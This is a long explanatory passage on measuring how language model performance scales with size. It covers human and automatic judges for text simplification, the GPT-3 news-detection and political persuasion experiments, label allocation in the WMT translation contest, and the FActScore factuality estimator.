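Inverse scaling does not occur on every task. Liu, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings*, ran a much smaller human evaluation in which four Llama models rewrote 20 technical sentences for schoolchildren. Three experts in language technology rated the 80 outputs on a five-point scale. Ratings rose with model size, with a rank correlation of 0.76.

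According to one of the benchmark's sentences, chemical plants with advanced payment systems need strong cybersecurity. The 1-billion-parameter model wrote that the payment systems help "keep the important things safe", which gets the meaning wrong. The 70-billion-parameter model correctly wrote that the plants need strong protection for their computers and money information.

This evaluation needed only 240 ratings because the effect was large and the models covered a seventyfold range of sizes. But the models came from three releases, Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, so differences in training may explain some of the improvement.

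On the full benchmark of 1,040 outputs, two cheaper alternatives to human rating, a standard readability formula and a newer simplicity metric, gave lower scores to the larger models. An evaluator who relied on either would have wrongly reported inverse scaling, because the human raters found that larger models did better.

Liu and colleagues assumed from the start that larger models write better simplifications, and they used the human ratings to check this. They then compared automatic judges by how closely their scores followed model size. The 80 rated outputs offer some support for the assumption on this task. But a judge chosen because it scores larger models higher can't provide independent evidence that larger models are better, and the assumption could be badly wrong on other tasks. On TruthfulQA in 2021, the same procedure would have favoured judges that marked the largest GPT-3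 model's superstitious answers as true.

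## Persuasion and news-writing experiments: participants spread across many model sizes

A grader can check a TruthfulQA answer against reliable sources, and a good automatic judge can learn to do much the same. But some evaluations measure how readers react to a text, such as whether it fools them or changes their minds. An automatic judge can only predict these reactions, and evaluators need human readers to check its predictions. Each extra model therefore requires more participants. Some teams have still covered many sizes by assigning a modest number of participants to each model and fitting one trend to all the results.

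### News articles by GPT-3

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 and tested whether people could tell its news articles from real ones. They took 25 headlines from the news site Newser and had GPT-3 models of eight sizes write an article of about 200 words for each. For each size, they recruited about 80 people in the United States and showed them 25 articles, roughly half of them real. Participants chose one of five answers, from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine". Accuracy is the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know", so guessing gives 50%.

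| Parameters | Participants after exclusions | Accuracy (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 73 | 76 | 72–80 |
| 350 million | 73 | 61 | 58–65 |
| 760 million | 57 | 68 | 64–72 |
| 1.3 billion | 65 | 62 | 59–65 |
| 2.7 billion | 69 | 62 | 58–65 |
| 6.7 billion | 71 | 60 | 56–63 |
| 13 billion | 68 | 55 | 52–58 |
| 175 billion | 71 | 52 | 49–54 |

Another group read articles from a deliberately bad model and reached 86% accuracy, so people could do the task when the text was poor enough. At $12 per participant, testing each model size cost about $960.

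Brown and colleagues summarised the decline with a power law, accuracy = a × size^(−b). Fitting one to the rounded scores above gives b ≈ 0.046, so accuracy falls by about a tenth with each tenfold increase in size. The formula can't hold for much larger models, because it reaches 50% at about 240 billion parameters and then drops below chance, which would require people to find the generated articles more human than the real ones.

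The table also shows that testing only two sizes can be misleading. People spotted articles by the 760-million-parameter model more often than those by the 350-million one, by 7 points or about 2.6 standard errors. An evaluator with only these two results would have concluded that larger models are easier to detect. One possible reason for the difference is that everyone assigned to a model judged the same 25 generated articles or half of them, and some articles were much easier to spot than others. For the largest model, accuracy ranged from 12% to 61% depending on the article. The intervals in the table account for variation between participants but not between articles, so they are probably too narrow.

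For articles of about 500 words, Brown and colleagues tested only the largest GPT-3 and a deliberately bad model. Participants' accuracy at telling the largest model's articles from human-written ones was again 52%. Without results for the sizes in between, we can't tell whether longer articles would have made the smaller models' writing easier to detect.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on texts by humans and six language models. Participants couldn't reliably tell human from model text, even for models with as few as 7 billion parameters. With fewer than 400 judgments per model on average, the study could have missed moderate differences. But if readers are already close to guessing with a small model, a larger model's text can hardly be more difficult to detect, so this kind of test can show little effect of model size. Loth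 and colleagues also found that accuracy fell after about 30 texts in a row, which limits how many useful labels one participant can provide.

### Single political messages from 24 models

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured whether messages written by language models changed people's opinions. The study tested 22 open models from five families, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are unpublished and which the researchers assumed to have 300 billion parameters each. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten issues, such as abolishing the electoral college.

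The experiment had 25,982 American participants. Most read one message and then rated their agreement with its position on a scale from 0 to 100. A control group gave ratings without reading anything, and the difference between the groups' averages is the persuasive effect.

The researchers divided the models into four size groups and gave each group the same number of participants. Each of the 14 smallest models got about 350 people, each of the six medium-sized ones about 810, and each of the four largest about 2,400.

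A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. The preregistered analysis fitted a straight line relating this effect to the natural logarithm of model size. The slope was 1.26 points (95% interval 0.65 to 1.87), equivalent to a gain of 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in size (1.5 to 4.3).

Hackenburg and colleagues emphasise that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5 7B, but the experiment would have missed a true gap of 3 points more often than not. The paper's fit statistics imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 30 points, so the difference between a model with 350 readers and one with 2,400 has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Messages also varied in persuasiveness, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so even with unlimited readers, a model's average over 30 messages would have a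 standard error of about 0.6 points.

The straight line implies a gap of 4.7 points between 7 and 300 billion parameters, which isn't small compared with an average effect of 5.8. The case for a smaller gap depends on the curve levelling off at the largest model sizes.

The team's 2024 preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, called the straight line a "log scaling law". The published version compares it with four other curves. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, which is S-shaped on a logarithmic scale and eventually flattens. It predicts that a model 100 times larger than the assumed 300 billion parameters would gain only 1.25 points. A power law fits the existing models almost as well but predicts a gain of perhaps 5 points. When the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result, the average errors were 1.40 points for the log-logistic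 curve and 1.51 for the power law. The experiment therefore shows that larger models were more persuasive within the range tested, but it provides much weaker evidence about models beyond that range.

The team also looked into why the larger models did better. They scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 were not persuasive at all, while the largest already had perfect scores. After the team adjusted for this score, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. Larger models may therefore have been more persuasive mainly because they reliably followed the prompt. The researchers warn that they did not design the experiment to establish this, and that the score could stand in for some other quality they didn't measure.

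### Conversations with 19 models

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three studies in which British adults discussed a political issue with a model that was trying to persuade them. Across the studies, 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

Seventeen of the 19 models contributed to the estimate of the scaling trend. The team measured their size by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. Compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. By outside estimates, the largest model, xAI's Grok-3, used over 60,000 times as much compute as the smallest, Qwen1.5 0.5B.

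Hackenburg and colleagues gave most of the open models identical post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot, on 100,000 ordinary conversations. They estimated the trend for these models separately:

| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in compute (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

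These are again straight lines on a logarithmic scale. The team also tried a flexible curve, which predicted models left out of the fit somewhat better for the group with identical post-training. But the improvement was slightly less than two standard errors, so they kept the straight line.

### How a fitted trend pools participants

In the first of these studies, the trend across the Qwen1.5 models is precise, although the individual results are not. The researchers gave all seven models in the table the same post-training.

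| Model | Compute (10²¹ operations) | Persuasive effect (points) | Standard error | Value on fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 7.2 | 1.24 | 0.64 | 0.9 |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 25.9 | 1.68 | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 57.6 | 3.07 | 0.62 | 3.3 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 168 | 5.44 | 0.50 | 4.6 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 336 | 4.89 | 0.51 | 5.4 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 768 | 7.35 | 0.55 | 6.4 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 1,296 | 6.26 | 0.58 | 7.1 |

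Comparing neighbouring sizes isn't very informative. The 14B model did worse than the 7B, and the 72B did worse than the 32B, but neither difference is larger than about 1.4 standard errors.

A fitted line uses all seven groups at once. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of a model's compute, y its persuasive effect and w = 1/SE² its weight, so that more precise results count for more. With x̄ and ȳ as the weighted averages, the slope is

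slope = Σ w(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ w(x − x̄)²

and its standard error is

1 / √Σ w(x − x̄)²

For these seven models, the first sum is 30.5 and the second is 11.1. The slope is therefore 30.5/11.1 ≈ 2.7 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 0.30. (All seven effects rely on the same control group, but an error in its average would move them all up or down together and leave the slope unchanged.)

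Every participant helps determine where the line falls, whichever model they talked to. If the 4B model's group happened to include people who were unusually hard to persuade, data from the other six groups would largely offset their effect on the line.

The calculation assumes that only sampling error moves models off the line. The points are somewhat more scattered than this would produce, which could be because models differ in ways unrelated to size or because the true trend is curved. Allowing for the extra scatter raises the standard error to about 0.44, and the slope is still six times as large.

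If the researchers had assigned all seven groups' participants to the 72B model, the standard error of its effect would have fallen from 0.58 to about 0.22, but they could not have estimated a slope across model sizes.

Pooling is less helpful for learning about one particular model. The 7B model's estimated effect is 4.6 points from the line but 5.4 points from its own participants' data. If this model is better than expected for its size, the line will underestimate its effect, and adding participants to the other groups won't fix that.

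### What the largest models alone would have shown

If Hackenburg and colleagues had tested only the largest model from each developer, they would have reported effects of 7.7 points for Qwen1.5 110B, 8.7 for Llama 3.1 405B in the first study, 9.1 for Grok-3 and between 10.5 and 11.4 for GPT-4.5, depending on the study. Readers could easily have concluded that effects this large require an enormous model.

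Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had much of the persuasive effect of far larger models in the same family. Llama 3.1 8B moved people by 5.2 points in the first study, 60% as much as the 405B version, and by 5.9 points in the second, 73% as much. Qwen1.5 7B had 87% of the effect of the 72B version. The smallest models were much weaker, and Qwen1.5 0.5B had hardly any effect. This matters for the risk of cheap political manipulation, because many people can run a 7B or 8B model on their own computer.

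Testing only the largest models would also have left unknown how the effect of post-training compares with that of size. The clearest case is Qwen1.5 72B, which the team tested in two versions built on the same pre-trained model. The version with the researchers' own basic post-training had an effect of 6.3 points, and the version post-trained by its developer, Alibaba, had an effect of 8.7. By the trend for models with identical post-training, gaining those 2.4 points through size alone would take about 20 times as much compute.

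Similarly, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the team believes both have the same scale. A hundredfold increase in compute would add only 3.2 points, based on the trend across all models.

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. In the second study, they trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to select the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn.

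| | Without reward model | With reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 9.8 |

The 405B model's effect without the reward model is 7.6 here rather than 8.1 because the team estimated it in a separate regression. The reward model added 3 points to the small Llama's effect, more than the original gap between the two sizes. This brought the small model to about the level of the August 2024 GPT-4o, which had an effect of 8.6 points in that study.

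In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that fine-tuning can make very small models as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. But fine-tuning the 8B model itself on successful conversations only raised its effect from 5.9 to 6.7 points. Most of the improvement came from using a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, a much larger model, as a reward model to choose between the small model's replies. This leaves open whether a small reward model would work as well, which matters for judging what people could do without access to a large model.

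### Separating size from family and post-training

Both persuasion studies included several sizes from the same families, so the effect of size can be separated from that of family, unlike on Challenge 300. In the single-message study, the team repeated its analysis with a separate baseline for each family, and size still mattered. They also checked that the result didn't depend on the smallest model, which often wrote incoherent messages, or on the assumed size of the two closed models.

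The conversation study's regression adjusts for differences between the three studies but not between model families, which do seem to differ. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen1.5 32B used almost the same amount of compute and had the same post-training, but their effects were 5.2 and 7.4 points, respectively. The Llama model had a quarter of the parameters but was trained on nearly four times as much text. It was about as persuasive as Qwen1.5 7B, so for this pair of families, the number of parameters predicts persuasion better than compute does. Effects also rose with size within each family, so differences between families can't explain the entire size trend.

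Giving every open model the same post-training prevents developers' choices from distorting the comparison, but it makes the results less realistic because most people use the developers' own versions. The trend for those versions is the uncertain one, at 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, and some of the compute figures are guesses. The estimate for GPT-4.5, for instance, relies on suggestions by industry insiders that it used about ten times as much as GPT-4. The same post-training may also not work equally well for every size, since 100,000 example conversations could help a large model more than a small one.

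### Judging the text automatically

Hackenburg and colleagues needed human participants to measure persuasion, but they used automatic judges for properties of the text. In the single-message study, two coauthors checked 200 messages for legibility, topic and position, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4's labels matched the resulting human labels 96% of the time, so the team used it to score all the messages. The 200 messages came from small, medium and large models, which makes it less likely that GPT-4 was accurate only for messages from some model sizes.

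In the conversation study, language models extracted 466,769 factual claims and rated their accuracy, far more than the team could have checked by hand. To validate these ratings, two professional fact-checkers assessed 198 messages, and their accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with the automatic ones. Among models with identical post-training, larger ones made more accurate claims. But over 30% of GPT-4.5's claims in the second study were inaccurate, about the same share as for Llama 3.1 8B.

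All 198 messages came from GPT-4o, and the team chose them to cover the whole range from inaccurate to accurate, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample would. The check therefore supports the automatic ratings for one large model but, unlike the tests of GPT-judge on TruthfulQA, can't show whether they are as reliable for small ones. Spreading the 198 messages over several model sizes would have required no more annotation and would have tested the ratings across the sizes being compared.

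## The WMT translation contest: from grading a selected subset to sampling every system

Hackenburg and colleagues chose their models to measure the effect of size. A contest aims instead to find the best system, so its organisers may save labels by leaving weaker entries ungraded. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a translation contest every year since 2006. Teams from universities and companies translate texts that are new to their systems, and the organisers add translations by well-known language models. People then grade the results separately for each language pair, such as English to Czech.

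In 2024, people graded 10 to 15 systems per language pair. In 2025 the organisers had systems from 36 teams, plus 24 systems they had added themselves, and they used automatic scores to pick about 18 per language pair for human grading. In 2026 they stopped dropping systems this way and gave the weaker ones fewer labels instead.

### How people grade a translation

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe the grading method, which they call Error Span Annotation (ESA). An annotator reads a source text and one system's translation, marks each error as minor or major, and then gives each segment, usually a paragraph, a score from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first should make the score more reliable, because the annotator has just looked for everything that is wrong. A system's result is the average score of its segments.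 (For two of the 16 language pairs, annotators also sorted the errors into categories, and a formula turned the errors into a score.)

Annotators graded about half of the test set, and every translated segment received two labels. English to Czech required 326 labels per system at an average of 79 seconds each, or about seven hours of work. English to Egyptian Arabic required 398 labels at 40 seconds each, or about four and a half hours. Producing the translations cost very little by comparison. AyaExpanse-32B, an open model from Cohere, translated the main test set for an estimated $5.70.

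Annotation cost therefore depended mainly on the number of systems. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) say in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that budget constraints kept them from grading every submission. For Egyptian Arabic, annotators spent about 85 hours on 18 systems and a human translation, and grading the other 19 systems would have doubled that time.

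### Which sizes entered the contest

The preliminary report says the organisers took the "largest or best-performing version" of each outside model. The later findings paper specifies that, for each popular family, they looked for the best constrained model and the best unconstrained one. A constrained system has at most 20 billion parameters and openly licensed weights, and all other systems are unconstrained.

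This rule often brought in two sizes of the same model family. AyaExpanse entered with 8 and 32 billion parameters, EuroLLM with 9 and 22 billion, Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion, and TowerPlus with 9 and 72 billion. The organisers took a single model from each closed family, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and left out cheaper tiers such as GPT-4.1 mini. The contest therefore had translations from more than one size of model in at least four families, but whether anyone could compare the sizes depended on which systems people graded.

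### How AutoRank chose the systems

The organisers made that choice with AutoRank, a combination of five automatic scores. One comes from CometKiwi-XL, a model trained to predict human ratings from only the source text and the translation. Two come from MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL and XCOMET-XL, which also predict human ratings but can use a human translation for comparison. The other two come from GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, which were used as judges and were also contestants.

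The five scores use different scales, so the organisers first standardised each one:

standardised score = (system's score − median score) / (highest score − 25th percentile)

Dividing by the distance to the 25th percentile, rather than to the lowest score, keeps one terrible system from compressing the differences among the others. The organisers then averaged each system's five results and rescaled the averages so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets N, the number of systems. The table applies the formula to the published scores of four of the 37 systems for Egyptian Arabic. One of the teams submitted Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation system with 7 billion parameters.

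| Standardised score | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Command A | AyaExpanse-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.84 | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Command A as judge | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Published AutoRank | 1.0 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 8.4 |

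Both judges preferred Gemini to Shy-hunyuan-MT, but the three trained metrics strongly preferred Shy-hunyuan-MT, which came first. Gemini came eighth.

Nobody has established how reliable these metrics are for Bhojpuri and Maasai. For those two languages, the organisers used only chrF++, which counts the character and word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human one.

### What the selection did to families

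From the AutoRank list for each language pair, the organisers first took the eight best constrained systems. They then added the best of the rest, constrained or not, until they had about 18. This gave small open systems a share of the labels that they might not have earned on AutoRank alone. But it did so without considering whether a small model's larger relative was also on the list:

| Family | English to Czech | English to Egyptian Arabic | English to Bhojpuri |
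|---|---|---|---|
| AyaExpanse (8B, 32B) | neither | 8B only | neither |
| EuroLLM (9B, 22B) | neither | neither | neither |
| Gemma 3 (12B, 27B) | 27B only | neither | 27B only |
| TowerPlus (9B, 72B) | 9B only | neither | neither |

Annotators didn't grade both sizes in any of these twelve cases. For Egyptian Arabic, this was because the organisers gave priority to constrained systems. AyaExpanse-32B had the 16th-best AutoRank and AyaExpanse-8B the 18th-best, so annotators would have graded both if the organisers had taken the top 18. Instead, the 8B version got in as one of the eight constrained systems, and the 32B version lost the last unconstrained place to Command A by a tenth of a point.

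People did grade both sizes in a few other language pairs, with odd results. In Icelandic, TowerPlus-9B came sixth, while TowerPlus-72B came somewhere between eighth and tenth. (The organisers give a range when a significance test can't separate neighbouring systems.) This apparent inverse scaling mixes size with training, as a comparison between families does, because Unbabel, the company behind TowerPlus, built the 9B version on Google's Gemma 2 and the 72B version on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Those two models may well have been trained on different amounts of Icelandic.

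The Maasai results are weak evidence about the effect of model size. AyaExpanse-8B came between fourth and sixth and the 32B version between seventh and thirteenth, but nearly all the translations were unusable, with the best system averaging 11.5 points out of 100. The annotators also hardly agreed with each other, and their scores had a correlation of 0.17.

### Where people disagreed with AutoRank

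AutoRank put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair. Kocmi and colleagues report that human graders placed it considerably lower, with its best result, in Korean, somewhere between first and third. Without the human grades, readers could have concluded that a model with 7 billion parameters translates better than GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a DeepSeek model with 671 billion. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and beat the other models in 14 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the strongest constrained system, so it was good for its size.

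Tuning is a likely reason for such reversals. Some teams trained their systems to score well on the kinds of metric AutoRank uses, or generated many translations and kept the one that scored highest on such a metric. The organisers chose one judging method, GEMBA-ESA, partly to limit this bias, but some participants had used it as a training signal too. For Egyptian Arabic, systems that teams had built for translation took the first seven places on AutoRank, ahead of every general-purpose model. Because small models are cheaper to specialise, as with Macaw, tuning can also distort comparisons between model sizes.

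AutoRank was also unreliable near the cut-off, where it mattered most for the selection. Among the 18 systems that people graded for Egyptian Arabic, AutoRank had placed Command A 15th, but people placed it third. IRB-MT, a system based on Gemma 3 12B, went from 17th to seventh. CommandR7B, a smaller Cohere model, went from last to somewhere between 11th and 14th. IRB-MT and CommandR7B would not have been graded without the priority for constrained systems. AyaExpanse-32B had almost exactly the same AutoRank as Command A but was not graded by people. It could therefore have done very well or quite badly with human graders, but its AutoRank position became its official result.

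These are the most striking cases rather than a random sample, so they don't show AutoRank's average error. But they do show that a system just below the cutoff is not reliably worse than one just above it.

### Dropping a weak system can change the order of the others

Leaving out weak systems can change the ranking of strong ones, depending on how a benchmark calculates its scores. In 2023, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues found that in HELM, the large set of automatic tests mentioned earlier, removing a low-ranked model could change which model came first. This was possible because HELM ranked models by mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over tasks.

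An invented example with five tasks shows how this can happen. On three tasks, model A comes first, model B second and a weak model, C, last. On the other two, B comes first, C second and A last. B then leads with a mean win rate of 70% to A's 60%. Without C, A leads with 60% to B's 40%, although neither model's answers have changed.

AutoRank has a milder version of this problem. The choice of weak systems affects the 25th percentile, which in turn affects the weight of each of the five metrics. For Egyptian Arabic, a commercial service listed as ONLINE-B scored 6.4 and GPT-4.1 scored 6.5, where lower is better. According to the formula above and the published scores, removing the five lowest-ranked systems would put GPT-4.1 ahead.

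The human scores don't have this weakness, because each system's average depends only on its own translations. Dropping the weak systems from the 2025 grading therefore couldn't change the leader, but it did remove information about those systems.

### The 2026 change: several translations side by side

WMT (2026) announced that people would grade all systems submitted that year and that automatic scores would no longer decide which ones to drop. The organisers reserved the right to exclude obviously broken systems and, if they received an extremely large number of submissions, the worst unconstrained ones. They also decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking.

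Two changes made this affordable. The first was to show annotators several translations of the same text at once. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrastive ESA* with professional translators on English-to-Japanese texts from the 2025 contest. The translators graded nine systems and a human translation on 97 segments, seeing one to four translations at a time. Some translations appeared twice so the team could check whether each translator graded consistently.

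| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Difference between two annotators (points) | Difference when one annotator repeats (points) | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Annotators needed 31% less time per segment with three translations on screen, partly because they had to read the source text only once. They also agreed more with each other, though their agreement with themselves didn't clearly change. Ranking stability, which measures how closely a ranking from part of the data matches the full one, also didn't clearly change (0.813 with three translations and 0.802 with one). Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three at a time.

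The saving over the 2025 method may be smaller than 31%. That figure compares showing three translations at once with showing one, both under the team's new instructions, which have clearer guidelines and a scale in steps of five points. In a smaller experiment with other annotators, the new instructions took 11% longer than the old ones when annotators saw one translation at a time. If the same were true in the larger experiment, the saving over the old method would be about 24%. Annotators also marked fewer errors when they saw several translations, possibly because they skipped some, so the time per marked error fell by only 13%.

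Showing translations together can also affect their scores. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was on the same screen. This effect is small compared with most differences between systems, but it works against small models, which will often appear next to better ones.

### Weaker systems sampled less

The second change was dynamic sampling, in which the scores so far determine which system people grade next. (Other adaptive methods use an automatic judge to decide which outputs need a human label, but this one uses only the human scores.) Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, describe several versions. The simplest works like this:

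1. People grade every system on the same few items, five in the team's simulations.
2. The evaluator ranks the systems by their average scores.
3. The evaluator picks the next system at random, with a probability proportional to 1/rank, so the leader is twice as likely to be picked as the runner-up and ten times as likely as the system in tenth place.
4. People grade that system on the first item for which it has no label yet, and the evaluator updates the ranking.
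5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the money runs out.

No system's probability of being sampled ever falls to zero, so a good system that does badly on the first few items gets fewer labels for a while but can still recover.

Take the fifteen-model example from the first section, with 3,000 graded outputs, scores near 70% and standard errors in percentage points. If the ranking settled immediately, the labels would be distributed as follows:

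| Place in the ranking | Labels, equal split | Standard error | Labels, 1/rank sampling | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3.2 | 886 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 | 446 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 200 | 3.2 | 299 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 200 | 3.2 | 181 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 200 | 3.2 | 115 | 4.3 |
| 15 | 200 | 3.2 | 64 | 5.7 |

The top four models get more labels than under an equal split, and the other eleven get fewer. (The evaluator needs at least 886 items for this. With a smaller test set, the leader runs out of ungraded items and the remaining labels go to other models.)

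Zouhar and colleagues tested the method by replaying 37 earlier WMT campaigns, in which people had graded an average of 15 systems on 570 items. They measured how well the ranking from a limited budget matched the ranking from all the labels. The average correlation was 0.951 with 1/rank sampling and 0.924 with an equal split.

That improvement applies almost entirely to the top of the table, because the team weighted each system by 1/rank². Swapping first and second place counts about 11,000 times as much as swapping 14th and 15th. Zouhar and colleagues say that their method gives up precision in the overall ranking to gain precision among the best models. They also prove that, if the scores of all systems are equally noisy, the best sampling probabilities are proportional to the square root of the weights. Weights of 1/rank² therefore give probabilities proportional to 1/rank, and equal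 weights give equal probabilities.

WMT used dynamic sampling live in 2026, and the organisers presented the results in a paper in Budapest that November. Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the paper with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". According to *In the Blind* (2026), which analyses the released data, the evaluation covered 48 systems in 23 campaigns and collected 102,060 annotation items, with 561,481 marked errors.

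The same analysis shows that only 19.2% of the translated segments received more than one label, whereas in 2025 all of them received two. If the repeated segments received two labels each, the average was about 1.2. Combined with the 31% time saving, this would let the budget for 18 systems in 2025 cover more than 40 on the same items, even if it were split equally among them. These two savings could therefore have provided much of what was needed to grade every system, without giving weak systems fewer labels. However, labeling fewer segments twice leaves less data on disagreement between annotators.

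### Whether dynamic sampling helps to compare sizes

Dynamic sampling is clearly better for this purpose than the 2025 selection, which left many models with no human labels. Mistral 7B, for example, took part in 2025, but people didn't grade it in any language pair. Under the new rules, a model like that gets at least some labels unless its output is broken.

It is worse than an equal split, though, because small general-purpose models usually rank low. If the largest model in a family comes second in the example above and the smallest comes last, together they get 510 labels, compared with 400 under an equal split. But the standard error of the gap between them is 6.1 points, compared with 4.6, because most of the error comes from the small model, which gets only 64 labels.

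An average over several families is affected less. If all five families in the example have their largest model in the top five and their smallest in the bottom five, the average gap has a standard error of about 2.7 points with 1/rank sampling and 2.0 with an equal split. 1/rank sampling would need about 70% more labels to match the equal split's precision. A standard error of 2.7 points is still small enough to detect a large effect of model size, though it might miss a moderate one.

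The order of the items can also introduce a bias, because weak models get labels only for the first items in the queue, while the strongest models may get them for the whole test set. Random order avoids this bias. But evaluators often want to put difficult items first, because they separate strong systems better. A small model's average would then come mainly from the hardest texts, and comparing plain averages would exaggerate the effect of size.

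Zouhar and colleagues correct for this by estimating the missing scores:

score = quality of the model + difficulty of the item + noise

In their simulations, the correction raised the correlation for 1/rank sampling from 0.849 to 0.903 when the easiest items came first. But like the linguistic benchmark's regression, the formula assumes that difficulty affects every model equally. If small models lose more on hard items, the error in the estimates will depend on model size. It is safer to compare two sizes using only the items on which people graded both. Because every model has the same queue of items, the large model's graded items will nearly always include the small model's.

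Annotators may also change how they use the scale, Zouhar and colleagues warn, because they see more and more good translations as grading goes on. Showing translations from a family's small and large models on the same screen would reduce this problem when comparing sizes, since the same person would grade both together. If screens are put together at random, the two models share a screen only by chance, and this happens less often when the small model is sampled less.

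An evaluator can also guarantee every model a minimum number of labels. In the example, a minimum of 150 would leave 1,350 labels to divide among the top four models in proportion to 1/rank. The leader would get 648 labels instead of 886, and its standard error would rise from 1.5 points to 1.8, still far below the 3.2 under an equal split. The standard error of the average gap between the largest and smallest models would fall from 2.7 points to 2.2, almost as low as under an equal split.

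## Automatic judges corrected with a few human labels

WMT could have people grade every system partly because a paragraph of translation takes about a minute to grade. Checking every claim in a biography takes much longer, so evaluators often leave most of that work to an automatic judge. The judge's scores may be too high or too low, by different amounts for different models. Evaluators can measure and remove this error with a few human labels, but those labels have to be for outputs from the model they want to score.

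### FActScore: three systems checked by people, ten more by an estimator

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) measured how accurately language models write biographies. They asked three commercial systems, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI, for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia articles. Freelancers split each biography into statements containing one piece of information, such as "ASAP is a TV show", and checked every statement against Wikipedia. A system's FActScore is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies it wrote, so refusals don't count.

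The average biography contained 26 to 41 statements, depending on the system, and cost $4 to check. At the freelancers' rates of $15 to $25 an hour, that is 10 to 16 minutes of work. The team therefore built an automatic judge, which it calls an estimator:

1. InstructGPT splits the biography into statements.
2. A search program finds five relevant passages in the person's Wikipedia article.
3. A language model reads the passages and a statement, and answers "True" or "False".
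4. The estimated score is the average share of "True" answers.

Min and colleagues recommend two versions. One uses ChatGPT in the third step. The other uses a small LLaMA model and counts a statement as supported only if a second program, which predicts hidden words from Wikipedia text, also accepts it. This is how they compared with the human scores:

| System | Human score | ChatGPT-based estimate (error) | LLaMA-based estimate (error) |
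|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 47.6 (+5.1) | 41.1 (−1.4) |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 65.1 (+6.8) | 58.7 (+0.4) |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 72.3 (+0.8) | 61.6 (−9.9) |

The error of less than 2% reported in the paper's abstract holds only if we choose the better version separately for each system, which requires human scores. Both versions ranked the three systems correctly, but each was off by at least 6.8 points on one system.

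The team then ran both versions on 500 new biographies from each of twelve models, ten of which people had not checked, and on 500 written by humans. Checking all 6,500 by hand would have cost $26,000. According to the README for the code, which ecosyste.ms' *FActScore* page reproduces, the estimator costs about $1 per 100 sentences, or $25 for 500 biographies of five sentences each. The README also gives the scores for two families with several sizes, Alpaca and Vicuna, both of which researchers built on Meta's LLaMA:

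| Model | ChatGPT-based estimate | LLaMA-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 39.7 | 36.5 |
| Alpaca 13B | 47.7 | 40.3 |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6 | 46.3 |
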